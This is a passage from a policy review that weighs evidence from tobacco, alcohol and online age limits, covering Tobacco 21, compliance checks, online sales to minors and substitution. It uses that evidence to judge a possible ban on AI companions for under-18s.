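The larger falls in the paper's abstract, 12.4% for cigarettes and 69.3% for e-cigarettes, apply only to the quarter of areas where people under 21 made up the largest share of the population. That share includes children, so a county with many young families could qualify as easily as a college town. The cigarette figure narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The e-cigarette figure is a change in logarithms reported as a percentage, and the correct figure is a fall of about 50%.

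Even the 7% fall is too large to be the effect of Tobacco 21 alone. People aged 18 to 20 are only about 5% of American adults. If they smoked as much as other adults, then a 14% fall in their smoking would lower total sales by

14% × 5% = 0.7%

and total sales would fall by only 5% if every one of them stopped. Buying across a state line cannot close the gap, since those purchases are part of the same 5%. The rest must come from chance or from something else that happened at about the same time, such as other tobacco policies. Coverage is a problem too. The scanners captured about half of purchases at drug stores but only 2% of those at convenience stores, and none online or in vape shops.

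Abouk and colleagues describe a study by Liber and co-authors, which found that sales fell more after Tobacco 21 for brands that young smokers disproportionately buy. This is better evidence of a real effect than total sales, though it still can't show who bought each packet.

### Urine samples and honest answers

Cotti and colleagues could also check what people said against urine samples from some of the adults in their data, which were tested for two substances. Cotinine forms when the body breaks down nicotine from any source, including e-cigarettes, and half of it disappears within a day. NNAL comes from a carcinogen found in tobacco but hardly at all in e-cigarette vapour, and its half-life is 18 to 45 days. If fewer young people smoked, levels of both should fall.

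Cotinine fell, although one set of models showed no significant change. NNAL mostly did not fall, and its estimated change was almost exactly zero in the model with the older comparison group. That estimate is too imprecise to show that people changed their answers and kept smoking. Its 95% range runs from a fall of about half to a rise of more than half, so it easily includes the 14% fall that the surveys suggest. Reported smoking did not fall significantly in this smaller sample either, so the urine tests do not clearly conflict with people's answers.

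They next tested whether the laws changed how honestly people reported smoking. Before the laws, about 81% of people whose NNAL was high enough to mark them as probable smokers said they smoked. Among 18- to 20-year-olds, the laws reduced that share by 70 to 74 percentage points.

An effect that large can't be right for young smokers in general, as some simple arithmetic shows:

share who report smoking = share who smoke × share of smokers who admit it

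The estimated 70-point fall in the share of young smokers who admit to smoking seems too large. If 23% of 18- to 20-year-olds smoke and 81% of them admit it, 18.6% report smoking. If the share who admit it fell by 70 points, to 11%, only 2.5% would report smoking, a fall of 16 points. Reported smoking actually fell by 2 or 3 points. The 70-point estimate also comes from only 851 observations, and an alternative method gave a fall of 122 points, which is impossible. Some people who seemed to be lying may also have been telling the truth. NNAL stays in the body for weeks, so someone who had recently stopped smoking could still test positive, and heavy exposure to secondhand smoke can also raise it.

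But by the same arithmetic, a small increase in concealment could produce the survey results. If smoking stayed at 23% and the share of smokers who admit it fell from 81% to 70%, reported smoking would drop from 18.6% to 16.1%. That 2.5-point fall is almost exactly the effect Cotti and colleagues estimated for the law. So even if their figure for concealment is several times too high, dishonest answers could account for all of the apparent benefit. The test found no similar rise in concealment among probable e-cigarette users, though with 222 observations it could easily have missed one.

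Concealment also complicates a more hopeful finding. Among people who neither smoked nor vaped at the start, those who had lived under Tobacco 21 and then turned 21 were 3.4 percentage points less likely to smoke than others their age. If this is right, the laws prevented some smoking instead of delaying it, as the study by Kaestner and Yarnoff suggested for alcohol. Yet probable smokers in this older group were also 48 percentage points less likely to admit smoking, although they could now buy cigarettes legally. Either they were still hiding it out of habit, or the model's estimates reflected something other than the law.

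### Smoking in pregnancy

Birth records offer a much larger sample and an outcome that nobody can misreport. *Tobacco 21 Laws, Prenatal Smoking, and Birth Outcomes* (Flynn, 2025) used 1.78 million births to mothers aged 18 to 21 from 2014 to 2020. Smoking in pregnancy was already falling before the laws, and faster in the states that did not adopt them. Flynn therefore compared each group of adopting states with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier trend matched theirs.

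He found no reduction in smoking before or during pregnancy, and no improvement in birth outcomes such as birth weight. His estimates rule out a fall of more than 6% in the share of mothers who smoked while pregnant, or of more than 5% in the number of cigarettes smoked per day. The result was the same for mothers without a high school diploma, who smoke the most, and in the states with the toughest laws.

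This is strong evidence about pregnant women but weaker about everyone else. Women who smoke while pregnant do so despite a powerful reason to stop, so they may be more addicted than other smokers and more determined to find cigarettes. Other researchers reached a different conclusion from the same records. According to Qiu and Sung, Bersak and co-authors found a modest fall in smoking among mothers aged 18 to 20, mainly because fewer of them smoked when they became pregnant. Both findings could be right if the true effect is a few per cent.

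Flynn's result also helps test whether the laws made young smokers less honest about their smoking. Mothers report their own smoking, so if the laws had made young smokers in general much less truthful, the reported rate should have dropped even if nobody quit. It did not drop by more than 6%. But pregnant women had reasons to hide their smoking long before Tobacco 21, so the laws may have given them little additional reason to lie.

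### Just under the limit and well below it

The evidence that higher age limits reduced smoking among under-18s comes mainly from 16- and 17-year-olds. Hansen and colleagues found less smoking in this group, whose members are the most likely to have 18-year-old friends. Cotti and colleagues found no fall among 12- to 17-year-olds as a whole. Abouk and colleagues found a small fall among 8th graders but advise caution, because smoking or vaping among younger pupils was already following a different trend in the places that adopted laws. In the review by Davies and colleagues, the estimate with the largest sample covers nearly 3 million pupils in grades 7, 9 and 11 under a single state's law, and it shows practically no change. Davies and colleagues rated the evidence for 11- to 17-year-olds as low in quality.

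Smoking among high school pupils in Needham, the first town to raise its age limit, fell from 12.9% to 6.7%. In nearby communities it fell from 14.8% to 12.0%, so Needham's drop was 3.4 percentage points larger. But a single town is weak evidence that higher limits work, and Davies and colleagues put the Needham study in their worst category for risk of bias. Li and colleagues add that the town's advantage faded after five years, perhaps because so few pupils still smoked.

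These results do not support the Institute of Medicine's forecast that 15- to 17-year-olds would benefit most, though that forecast covered many years. The supply argument may apply only to pupils close in age to a legal buyer. A 13-year-old probably has few 18-year-old friends, and may get cigarettes from a parent or older sibling whom the law does not affect.

The Tobacco 21 studies only test whether 14-year-olds benefit when slightly older people lose legal access, because selling tobacco to 14-year-olds was already illegal. The studies therefore don't show that age limits do nothing for 14-year-olds. A ban on AI companions for everyone under 18 would take legal access away from 14-year-olds themselves. In that respect they would be more like the 18- to 20-year-olds under Tobacco 21, who did cut back, although a 14-year-old differs from a 19-year-old in many other ways.

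### Measuring use after a ban

A ban on AI companions could lead teenagers to hide their use, as with tobacco and perhaps more so, because many already use companions without their parents knowing. A teenager who gets around an age check has a new reason to keep quiet, even if the law punishes only the company. If reported use fell by a tenth after a ban, that would be weak evidence that actual use had fallen.

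Evaluators therefore need a second source that doesn't depend on what teenagers say. Total downloads or subscriptions, like total cigarette sales, could hide a change among minors because adults may make up most of the market. Company logs record every conversation, but a law gives a 15-year-old a reason to claim to be 18, so the number of minors in the logs could collapse while the same teenagers kept talking to their AI companions. It would be better to recruit a group of teenagers before the law takes effect and, with their consent, record which services their phones connect to. Their survey answers could then be compared with these records, as Cotti and colleagues compared answers with urine samples, but in a group large enough to measure a change of a few percentage points.

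## How much depends on whether sellers obey?

Inspections and penalties can get most shops to refuse minors. It is much less certain that fewer minors then smoke, and researchers have argued about this since the 1990s. The effect on smoking is probably small at the levels of compliance that most places reach, and official tests overstate how often shops refuse a teenager who knows which one to try. Online sellers of tobacco and alcohol have mostly been worse than shops at refusing minors.

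### How test purchases work

In a typical programme, inspectors send a supervised minor into each shop in a sample and count any sale against that shop. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?* (Lee, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) reviews 47 publications on such tests, and its title is the standard American script. The tester is usually a non-smoker who says that line, gives a true age if the clerk asks, and shows no ID.

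Researchers often test alcohol sales with adult buyers. In *Prevention Trial in the Cherokee Nation*, the buyers were at least 21 but looked younger, and they tried to buy alcohol without showing ID. Before the trial's programme began, they succeeded in 17% to 32% of attempts. Nobody breaks the law in such a test, but it can't show whether clerks read the IDs they ask for.

The main American programme began in 1992 with the Synar Amendment, which tied federal funding to a tobacco age limit of 18. States had to enforce the limit and test a representative sample of shops every year. A state where 20% or more of shops sold to the testers risked losing part of its grant. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* (DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher, 2009) reports that average compliance in 36 states rose from 77% in 1997 to 88% in 2003. The gap between the best and worst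 states shrank from 53 percentage points to 20, so the worst must have improved a great deal.

However, the states tested their own shops and stood to lose money if those shops did badly. DiFranza and colleagues mention 14 features of state procedures that could have inflated the results. The tester's age alone makes a large difference. In a Massachusetts study that Lee and colleagues cite, 13-year-olds succeeded in 4.2% of their attempts to buy and 16-year-olds in 30.5%. Shops like these would easily pass the Synar test with 13-year-old buyers but fail it with 16-year-olds.

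The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run its own inspections since 2010. By September 2015 it had allocated $178 million for them and carried out 495,000, or about $360 per inspection. It can warn a shop, fine it or bar it from selling tobacco, and it doesn't have to prove that the clerk knew the buyer was under age.

### Do obedient shops mean fewer smokers?

*Can illegal cigarette sales to underage youth be prevented* (Stead and Lancaster, 2005) is a Cochrane systematic review of 35 studies. Active enforcement and broader education campaigns reduced illegal sales more than just giving shopkeepers information, but no method achieved complete and lasting compliance. Three controlled trials found little effect on how easily young people thought they could get tobacco or on how many of them smoked.

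Fines may not be essential to getting shops to obey. In *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers*, a municipality informed shops about the law, sent in testers who looked under age, and told the shops their results. Refusals rose from 70% to 96%, while a comparison group, which had less room to improve, went from 80% to 85%. In Lithuania, researchers warned shop chains that tests were coming, but this made no significant difference, and about 45% of the test purchases succeeded, according to *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*. Shops may find it easier to believe that someone is checking when they have just received their own results.

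Getting more shops to obey the law does not always reduce smoking among minors. *The effect of enforcing tobacco-sales laws on adolescents' access to tobacco* (Rigotti, DiFranza and colleagues, 1997) reports a two-year trial in six Massachusetts communities, three of which enforced the law. At the start, 68% of shops sold to minors. By the end, 18% did in the communities with enforcement and 55% in the others. Yet in surveys of 22,021 pupils, those under 18 reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco and no drop in smoking.

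Fichtenberg and Glantz reached a similar conclusion in a 2002 meta-analysis, which Richardson, Hemsing and colleagues (2009) describe in *Preventing Smoking in Young People*. The share of young people who had smoked in the past month was on average 1.5 percentage points lower in communities that tried to restrict sales, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 2.9 points higher. All four controlled studies in their review reported compliance of at least 82%. The medical news service HealthDay reported that a trial by Cummings and colleagues in 12 New York State communities found only about a 1% drop in frequent smoking. Police ran the checks in half of those communities.

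By contrast, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Enforcing Laws Prohibiting Cigarette Sales to Kids Reduces Youth Smoking* cites a study of 14 Minnesota communities in which new local ordinances and enforcement significantly reduced smoking.

DiFranza, an author of the Massachusetts trial, disputes that enforcement fails. In their 2009 paper, DiFranza and colleagues argue that the unsuccessful programmes were too short or never persuaded shops to obey, and that restricted access may take several years to affect older teenagers. They tested this with a 2003 survey of 16,244 pupils, nearly all aged 15 to 17. For each extra percentage point of compliance in a pupil's state over the previous seven years, the odds of daily smoking (the number of pupils who smoke daily divided by the number who don't) were about 2% lower.

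Compliance had risen by 10.4 points, so the combined effect on the odds would be

0.98^10.4 ≈ 0.81

or a reduction of about 19%. (DiFranza and colleagues multiply 2% by 10.4 and get 20.8%.) In 2003, 8.9% of the pupils smoked daily. Without the rise in compliance, the figure would have been about 10.8%. Better compliance would then explain about a fifth of the fall from 18.0% in 1997, and by their estimates higher cigarette prices did about twice as much.

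This result is weaker than the number of pupils suggests, because compliance varied only between states and the study was in effect comparing 36 places. The analysis accounted for similarities between pupils at the same school but not between pupils in the same state, which probably makes the estimate look too precise. The estimate was only narrowly statistically significant to begin with. States where people dislike smoking may also enforce the law better and have fewer young smokers for other reasons. It is somewhat reassuring that adjusting for cigarette prices, which partly reflect such attitudes, did not change the result.

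The Massachusetts trial provides another check. Compliance there ended up 37 points higher in the communities with enforcement. If each point cut the odds of daily smoking by 2%, the odds should eventually have been

0.98^37 ≈ 0.47

times those in the other communities, or less than half. Two years may be too short for the full effect, but an effect that large should have left some trace. The 2% figure therefore can't be a general rule, even if it is roughly right for the states in 2003.

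Still, the two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions. DiFranza's figures imply a fall of about 1.9 percentage points in daily smoking. Fichtenberg and Glantz's pooled estimate is a fall of 1.5 points in smoking of any frequency, with a range that includes much larger falls. The sceptics' evidence therefore leaves room for a modest effect, though it rules out a dramatic one.

Enforcement could be worth paying for even if its effect is modest. DiFranza and colleagues estimate that it costs $330 per year of life saved, assuming $150 per shop each year. If the benefit were only a tenth of their estimate, the cost would be about $3,300 per year of life saved, still well below the $10,000 to $25,000 they quote for bowel cancer screening.

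### Why a few willing shops might supply a whole town

Suppose enforcement raises compliance among a town's 40 tobacco shops from 50% to 90%, so that four shops sell to minors instead of 20. A young stranger trying shops at random would need about eight attempts to find one that would sell to them, up from two. But a local teenager can ask a friend which shops sell to minors and go straight to one, and those shops can restock as needed. If most teenagers do this, teenage smoking should hardly change until the last few shops stop selling to them.

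This would explain the result in Massachusetts. It also fits the estimates in *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities*, which cites a 2% reduction in youth smoking under standard enforcement and up to 25% under perfect compliance. No community has achieved perfect compliance, so the second figure is hypothetical.

Other data suggest that the argument goes too far. The same paper reports that the proportion of young people who said they bought their cigarettes in shops fell from 40% in 1997 to 9% in 2010. If a few shops willing to sell to them were as good as a town full of such shops, that share should not have fallen so much. Many of those young people may have turned to friends or family instead, but shops had clearly become less convenient.

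DiFranza and colleagues found that enforcement had an effect on daily smoking but found none on whether pupils had ever tried tobacco. Richardson and colleagues describe a similar result in a 2006 study by Ross and co-authors, where compliance mattered more for pupils who were closer to smoking regularly. On the argument above, enforcement should affect regular smokers least, because they have the most reason to find the shop that still sells. DiFranza's explanation is that beginners mostly get cigarettes from friends, while daily smokers have to buy their own and are sometimes refused.

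Finland is a useful case because it changed sellers' duties separately from the age limit. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) describes a study by Rimpela and Rainio, who found no immediate effect when Finland raised its tobacco age from 16 to 18 in 1995. In 2000 Finland began requiring shops to make and carry out a plan to prevent underage sales. Smoking then fell among 14- and 16-year-olds, but not among people aged 18 and over. Even so, 72% of the adolescents surveyed in 2002 and 2003 said it was easy to buy tobacco in shops. Other changes in teenage life could have contributed to the fall, but the timing suggests that sellers' behaviour can affect underage smoking even while most adolescents find tobacco easy to buy.

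### What a scripted tester misses

Unlike official testers, real buyers smoke, choose their shop, and often know the clerk. Lee and colleagues collected experiments in which researchers changed one or more of these details and compared the result with a standard test.

| What the tester did | Odds of a sale, relative to a standard test (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Was a smoker, and dressed and behaved as usual | 5.7 times (1.5 to 22.0) |
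| Had bought small items from the same clerk on four earlier visits | 5.5 times (2.9 to 10.4) |
| Insisted on being 18 but showed no ID | 4.2 times (1.7 to 10.6) |
| Flashed a genuine ID while asking | 3.8 times (2.1 to 7.0) |
| Presented a note from "dad" | 0.13 times (0.06 to 0.32) |

Lying about age made no difference in two other experiments. The results for smokers and familiar customers matter more, because these are the people the laws are meant to stop. Suppose 90% of attempts to buy fail in official tests. The odds of a sale are then 10 to 90, or 0.11. If a familiar customer's odds are 5.5 times as high, they are about 0.61, or a 38% chance of a sale. Sellers who comply 90% of the time in the tests would then comply only 62% of the time with that customer. This estimate is rough because most of the experiments took place more than 20 years ago and the ratio may differ from town to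 town.

Teenagers also report that shops often sell to them. In ten Massachusetts communities where shops refused official testers at least 90% of the time, young smokers said they were refused somewhere between "hardly ever" and "sometimes". *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law* found that only 17% of school pupils who tried to buy cigarettes in 2020 said that a clerk had refused because of their age. Pupils who expect a refusal don't try, so that figure understates how often shops would refuse a random minor, but it does cover the pupils who are getting cigarettes from shops.

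A single visit also misses shops that sell only some of the time. In a Colorado study, 16.8% of shops sold to a tester on the first visit, but 25.3% sold on at least one of two visits. The buyer's appearance matters too. *E-Cigarette Sales to School-Uniformed Adolescents in China* found that buyers in school uniform had more difficulty buying e-cigarettes.

Programmes use such artificial scripts partly because officials worry about entrapping shopkeepers. Lee and colleagues think this worry is mostly unfounded, because merely giving a shop the chance to break the law is not entrapment. They recommend using 17-year-olds, letting them dress normally, and sending them back to the same shop.

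This evidence makes DiFranza's defence more plausible. If smokers' odds of a sale were 5.7 times those of the testers in the Massachusetts trial, then 82% compliance in the tests meant that shops refused only about 44% of real smokers' attempts, too few to expect much effect on smoking. But the gap between tests and real sales also makes the defence hard to disprove, since a supporter of enforcement can attribute any failure to sales that the tests missed. A fairer test would measure compliance using realistic buyers and track smoking in the same places for several years.

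### Alcohol checks and the laws around them

*Strategies to Prevent Underage Drinking* reports that compliance checks can also significantly reduce alcohol sales to minors. It favours fines and licence suspensions that an agency can impose without a criminal trial, because sellers can be more certain of being punished for a violation. The Institute of Medicine likewise lists certainty, speed and severity as what makes a penalty an effective deterrent. Training staff to spot underage customers is unlikely to reduce sales by itself, though it may make businesses less hostile to enforcement.

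It is less clear how long a check's effect lasts. *Community Prevention of Young Adult Drinking and Associated Problems* suggests that some compliance remains after enforcement declines, but does not estimate how much or for how long. The tobacco evidence is not encouraging, as few communities in the Cochrane review kept compliance high. Finland's first age limit for tobacco, in 1977, produced only a small, short-lived fall in sales to minors and in smoking.

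Some people obey a law whether or not anyone enforces it. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* gives this as one reason America's drinking age reduced drinking and crashes despite weak enforcement. Age limits can therefore do some good even when compliance is poor, and the effect of extra inspections differs from the effect of having a limit.

States also have many supporting laws, and Fell and colleagues tried to find out which ones save lives. They scored 20 kinds of underage drinking law by strength, then compared the scores with the ratio of drivers under 21 in fatal crashes who had been drinking to those who had not, allowing for seat belt laws, the economy and beer consumption. Nine of the laws were associated with a significant fall in this ratio, according to NORC's *New Research Reveals Nine Laws Particularly Effective in Reducing Underage Drinking Fatalities* (2016).

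| Law | Fall in the ratio |
|---|---|
| Helps retailers detect fake ID | 11.9% |
| Takes away the driving licence of a minor who uses alcohol | 7.9% |
| Bans possession by minors | 7.7% |
| Bans purchase by minors | 4.2% |
| Requires bartenders to be at least 21 | 4.1% |
| Sets up a state programme for training servers | 3.8% |
| Sets a very low blood alcohol limit for young drivers | 2.9% |
| Makes bars and shops liable for harm their customers cause | 2.5% |
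| Makes private hosts liable | 1.7% |

The law with the largest effect makes it easier for sellers to check ages, for example through a distinctive driving licence for people under 21 or a machine that detects fakes. This is a useful hint for any age limit, but the exact ranking of the laws is unreliable because states that pass one of them often have several others. With 20 laws in the analysis, one could also easily appear effective by chance.

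Fell and colleagues estimate that the nine laws save 1,135 lives a year, which is probably too high. Carpenter and Dobkin estimate that the drinking age as a whole prevents 8 deaths per 100,000 people aged 18 to 20, or only about 1,000 deaths a year. The two figures don't cover the same deaths, since young drivers also kill people of other ages, but it would be odd if the supporting laws saved more lives than the limit they support.

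Four of the nine laws punish young people themselves: the bans on possession and purchase, the loss of a driving licence, and the very low blood alcohol limit. Other evidence on such laws conflicts. NAHIC (2015), an adolescent health centre at the University of California, San Francisco, found more teenage drinking in states that take away young drinkers' driving licences, but it warns that states that already have a drinking problem may be more likely to pass these laws. Both findings could also be correct if the penalty keeps young drinkers off the road without making them drink less.

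*Effects of Youth Tobacco Access and Possession Policy Interventions* reports a randomised trial in which Jason and colleagues assigned 24 towns either to restrict tobacco sales or to restrict sales and fine minors for possession. Smoking among pupils rose from 8.9% to 13.0% in the towns that only restricted sales, and from 9.0% to 10.9% in those that also fined minors. Fines may have prevented some smoking, but they also give pupils a reason to hide it in a survey, so part of the 2.2-point difference between the increases could be concealment.

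*Strengthening Communities’ Youth Access Policies May Facilitate Clean Indoor Air Action* (Jason, Hunt and colleagues, 2007) reports that by 2007, 45 American states punished minors for possessing, using or buying tobacco. Opponents thought these laws were misguided and hard to enforce. Similar penalties for using AI companions would have another drawback, because a teenager who feared a fine might not tell an adult about a disturbing conversation.

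### What happened when minors ordered online

Among tobacco and alcohol sellers, websites are the closest precedent for a chatbot company because the seller never sees the buyer. Researchers at the University of North Carolina ran the first online test purchases of cigarettes, described in the university's magazine, Endeavors. They then did the same with alcohol, as reported in Alcohol Reports' *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors* (2012), and with e-cigarettes, as reported by the university's cancer centre, UNC Lineberger. In *Online Purchase Attempts of Flavored E-Cigarettes to Minors in California*, researchers posed as minors before and after a state ban on flavoured tobacco.

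| Source | Product | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Endeavors | Cigarettes, results published in 2003 | About 91% |
| Alcohol Reports | Alcohol, 2011 | 45 of 100 |
| UNC Lineberger | E-cigarettes | 75 of 98 |
| *Online Purchase Attempts of Flavored E-Cigarettes to Minors in California* | Flavoured e-cigarettes, before the ban | 12 of 23 |
| The same study | Flavoured e-cigarettes, after the ban | 14 of 23 |

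In the North Carolina e-cigarette study, only five orders failed because of an age check, while 18 failed for other reasons, such as a broken website. Excluding those 18, minors succeeded in 94% of attempts. For alcohol, age checks stopped 28 orders and other problems stopped 27. Excluding those 27 raises the success rate from 45% to 62%.

North Carolina required online tobacco sellers, including these, to have another company check each buyer's age against public records. About a third of the e-cigarette sellers asked for a date of birth, but in most cases they didn't use it for such a check. Five claimed to verify age on delivery, but none did. Couriers left 95% of the parcels at the door, according to Healio (2015).

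Congress extended stricter federal rules to e-cigarettes in 2020. Sellers must now verify ID online, use private couriers and get an adult's signature on delivery, according to Truth Initiative's *Lax enforcement of online e-cigarette sales puts youth at risk*. Yet UC San Diego's *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Fail to Comply with Sale Regulations* reports that when 16 people in San Diego County placed 156 orders for flavoured vapes, 67% arrived, and couriers scanned the ID of only 1% of buyers. The postal service carried 81% of the deliveries, although federal law forbids it to carry vapes. The study did not test sales to minors, but if nobody checks ID, a minor's order will arrive as easily as an adult's.

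Few online tobacco retailers do much to keep minors out of their websites. *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing* looked at 47 of them. Fifteen did nothing to stop minors from browsing, and nearly all the others relied on visitors to state their own age. Warning letters from the FDA seldom lead online sellers to fix their violations, according to *Marketing by online tobacco retailers*.

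One likely reason for the poor results is that hardly anyone regularly inspects online sellers. Parts of San Diego County ban online tobacco sales completely, but *From Click to Doorstep* (Leas, 2026) notes that nobody knows how well sellers comply, because no system monitors them.

California's experience with alcohol delivery suggests that online ordering doesn't have to be this lax. When the state's alcohol regulator placed test orders through delivery apps and other delivery firms in 2020, minors got alcohol 80% of the time. By 2022 the figure was between 14% and 20%, about the same as in shops, according to R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank. R Street attributes the early failures to companies having to learn new rules during the pandemic. Pressure from the regulator may also have helped, and couriers could ask for ID at the door.

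Other companies can also cut off sellers whom inspectors cannot reach. Card companies and PayPal stopped processing payments for online tobacco sales, and carriers such as UPS and FedEx refused to deliver tobacco, according to UNC HPDP's *Groundbreaking HPDP research to study online alcohol sales* (2009). But these policies also need enforcement. In the San Diego study, about 9% of the vapes arrived through couriers whose rules restricted tobacco shipments.

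AI companions aren't delivered, so no courier can check a user's age if the check at sign-up is weak. Research on online age checks is also poorly suited to showing whether the whole process works. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications and found that studies of regulated products mostly audit sellers' compliance, while studies of biometric methods evaluate the algorithms. An accurate algorithm is of little use if the company seldom runs it or ignores the result. A regulator could use test accounts to check whether the company runs the algorithm and acts on the result. These tests need no shop visits and are easy to repeat, but the accounts would have to behave like those of real teenagers, including teenagers who lie about their age.

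## Where do minors turn when they are refused?

Young people who lose easy access to a product often get it from someone else, replace it with something similar or find a seller who doesn't check. After Tobacco 21, most of the young adults who stopped buying their own cigarettes probably got them from other people. After American states required age checks on pornography sites, adults spent only about 10% less time on such sites. A limit can still reduce harm when many people switch, but the benefit depends on how many switch and how harmful the alternatives are.

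A 17-year-old refused cigarettes at a shop can ask an older friend to buy them (another source), take up vaping (another product) or try another shop (another place). Governments can make it harder to switch shops by enforcing the law more evenly, and harder to switch products by choosing carefully which ones the law covers. They can do much less about friends. A new product may also be safer or more dangerous than the old one, while cigarettes from a friend carry the same risk as those from a shop.

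### Friends and family

Most American smokers aged 16 and 17 already relied on other people for cigarettes before Tobacco 21, and shops matter even less for e-cigarettes. In *Examining Early Effects of Tobacco 21 on Substance Use among Teenagers* (2021), an earlier version of their study of school pupils, Abouk, De and Pesko cite a 2017 federal survey in which only 13.6% of young vapers usually bought their e-cigarettes in shops. They add that vapers may need to buy less often than smokers, because an e-cigarette can hold more nicotine. Alcohol is probably at least as easy to get without a shop, since many parents keep it at home.

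When shops begin to obey the law, some of their young customers turn to other suppliers. Figures from Cotti and colleagues on Tobacco 21 give a rough idea of how many. Of every 100 smokers aged 18 to 20, 89 bought their own cigarettes before the law and 11 got them from someone else. If the law reduced the number of smokers by 12%, the middle of the estimated range, 88 would remain. The share who bought their own fell by 33 percentage points, to 56%, so about 49 of the 88 would still buy their own and 39 would rely on someone else.

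- Stopped buying their own: 89 − 49 = 40
- Gave up smoking: 100 − 88 = 12
- Found another supplier: 39 − 11 = 28

By this estimate, about 70% of those who stopped buying their own cigarettes kept smoking by getting them through other people. The calculation assumes that the group contained the same people throughout, and both of the effects it uses are uncertain. If some of the 12 were hiding their smoking, the true share is higher than 70%.

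Still, a friend is a less reliable source than a shop. Friends run out, expect something in return or get tired of being asked, which may be why some people gave up. Richardson and colleagues conclude that supply by friends may undermine enforcement against shops. This is a plausible explanation for disappointing results, but the review couldn't quantify it because only two of its studies measured smoking itself. Richardson and colleagues also describe an earlier review in which Levy and Friend warned that when some shops stop selling to minors, others may sell more, especially if they don't expect a penalty.

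An older friend or a parent could supply an AI companion too, by passing the age check and handing over the account. This could be harder to prevent than the supply of cigarettes, because a packet lasts a few days and an account can last for years. Some parents already help children get round online age checks. In BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17 for the UK government, half of those who had got round an age check had learned how from friends their own age and 10% from a parent or guardian.

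### Switching to another product

American states began setting minimum ages for e-cigarettes in 2010, and a federal limit followed in 2016, according to *Effects of E-Cigarette Minimum Legal Sales Ages on Youth Tobacco Use* (Pesko, 2022). These limits seem to have reduced vaping. *Regression Discontinuity Evidence on the Effectiveness of the Minimum Legal E-Cigarette Purchasing Age*, by DeSimone, Grossman and Ziebarth, found that among pupils in their final year of high school, an age limit of 18 cut underage vaping by 15% to 20% and frequent vaping by 20% to 40%.

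But some of those teenagers may have smoked instead. The systematic review *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* describes a study by Friedman that used federal survey data from 2002 to 2013. Friedman found that state bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors raised smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds by 0.9 percentage points, compared with states without one. The increase appeared only after a ban took effect and only among people under 18, so a general change in attitudes to smoking is an unlikely cause.

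The increase is surprisingly large, however. By 2018 one in five high school pupils vaped, but vaping was much less common in 2013, when Friedman's data end. If 5% of teenagers vaped and a ban cut this by a fifth, only 1% of teenagers would have given up vaping. Nearly all of them would have had to smoke instead to raise smoking by 0.9 percentage points. Chance, or some other difference between the states, may therefore explain part of the result.

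The direction of the effect has more support. Abouk and colleagues list three other studies in which age limits on e-cigarettes increased smoking, and one in which the limits reduced it. These studies are not fully independent because they all examine much the same laws.

Tobacco 21 doesn't seem to have caused a similar switch. Abouk and colleagues found no evidence that the laws changed how many pupils vaped, drank or used cannabis. This is compatible with Friedman's result. Before e-cigarettes had age limits, a 16-year-old could legally buy them but not cigarettes, and the limits removed that reason to prefer vaping. The campaign for Tobacco 21, by contrast, sought to raise the age for all nicotine products together, so vaping did not become an easier alternative to smoking.

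A law that covered only products marketed as AI companions would be more like the early limits on e-cigarettes, because minors could still have the same conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. Whether that would be a problem depends on which product is worse for them. Almost everyone agrees that cigarettes are more harmful than e-cigarettes, but there is no such agreement on whether AI companions or general-purpose chatbots are more harmful.

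Bans on flavoured e-cigarettes resemble feature limits, since they leave the product on sale but make it less appealing. The review *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* describes a study of 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29. In states that restricted flavours, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2. If all the additional smokers were former vapers, about 60% of the people who gave up daily vaping took up daily smoking.

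That result comes from adults, and other differences between states could explain some of it. In another study in the same review, flavour bans made no significant difference to how many 12- to 17-year-olds started vaping, probably because this group was already buying illegally. Even so, the same could happen with chatbots. If a law stopped companions from flirting with minors, some teenagers might accept the tamer version and others might look for a bot that still flirted.

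It is less clear whether a higher drinking age pushes young people towards cannabis. If people under 21 used cannabis because they couldn't buy alcohol, they should use less after turning 21. In the Californian data that Carpenter and Dobkin analysed, drug arrests rose slightly at 21. This is only weak evidence against a large switch to cannabis, because arrests are a poor measure of cannabis use. The drinking age doesn't seem to affect smoking much, according to a study by Yörük and Yörük that Abouk and colleagues cite.

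### Age checks on pornography sites in America

Going elsewhere online takes much less effort than driving to a shop in the next state. Much of the evidence on how often people do this comes from pornography sites. Louisiana began requiring these sites to check ages in January 2023, and 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026).

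Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of these states, including adults willing to prove their age. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, kept operating without age checks. Many smaller sites ignored the laws too. Georgia Tech researchers detected age verification services on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, but found low compliance among sites that describe themselves as mainly adult. Their method could miss checks that appear only after a user logs in.

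*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to compare states that passed an age-verification law with a weighted mix of states that did not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, had risen by 24%. The researchers registered their method in advance. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), reports 3,200 estimates from variations of the analysis, which were consistent with their predictions.

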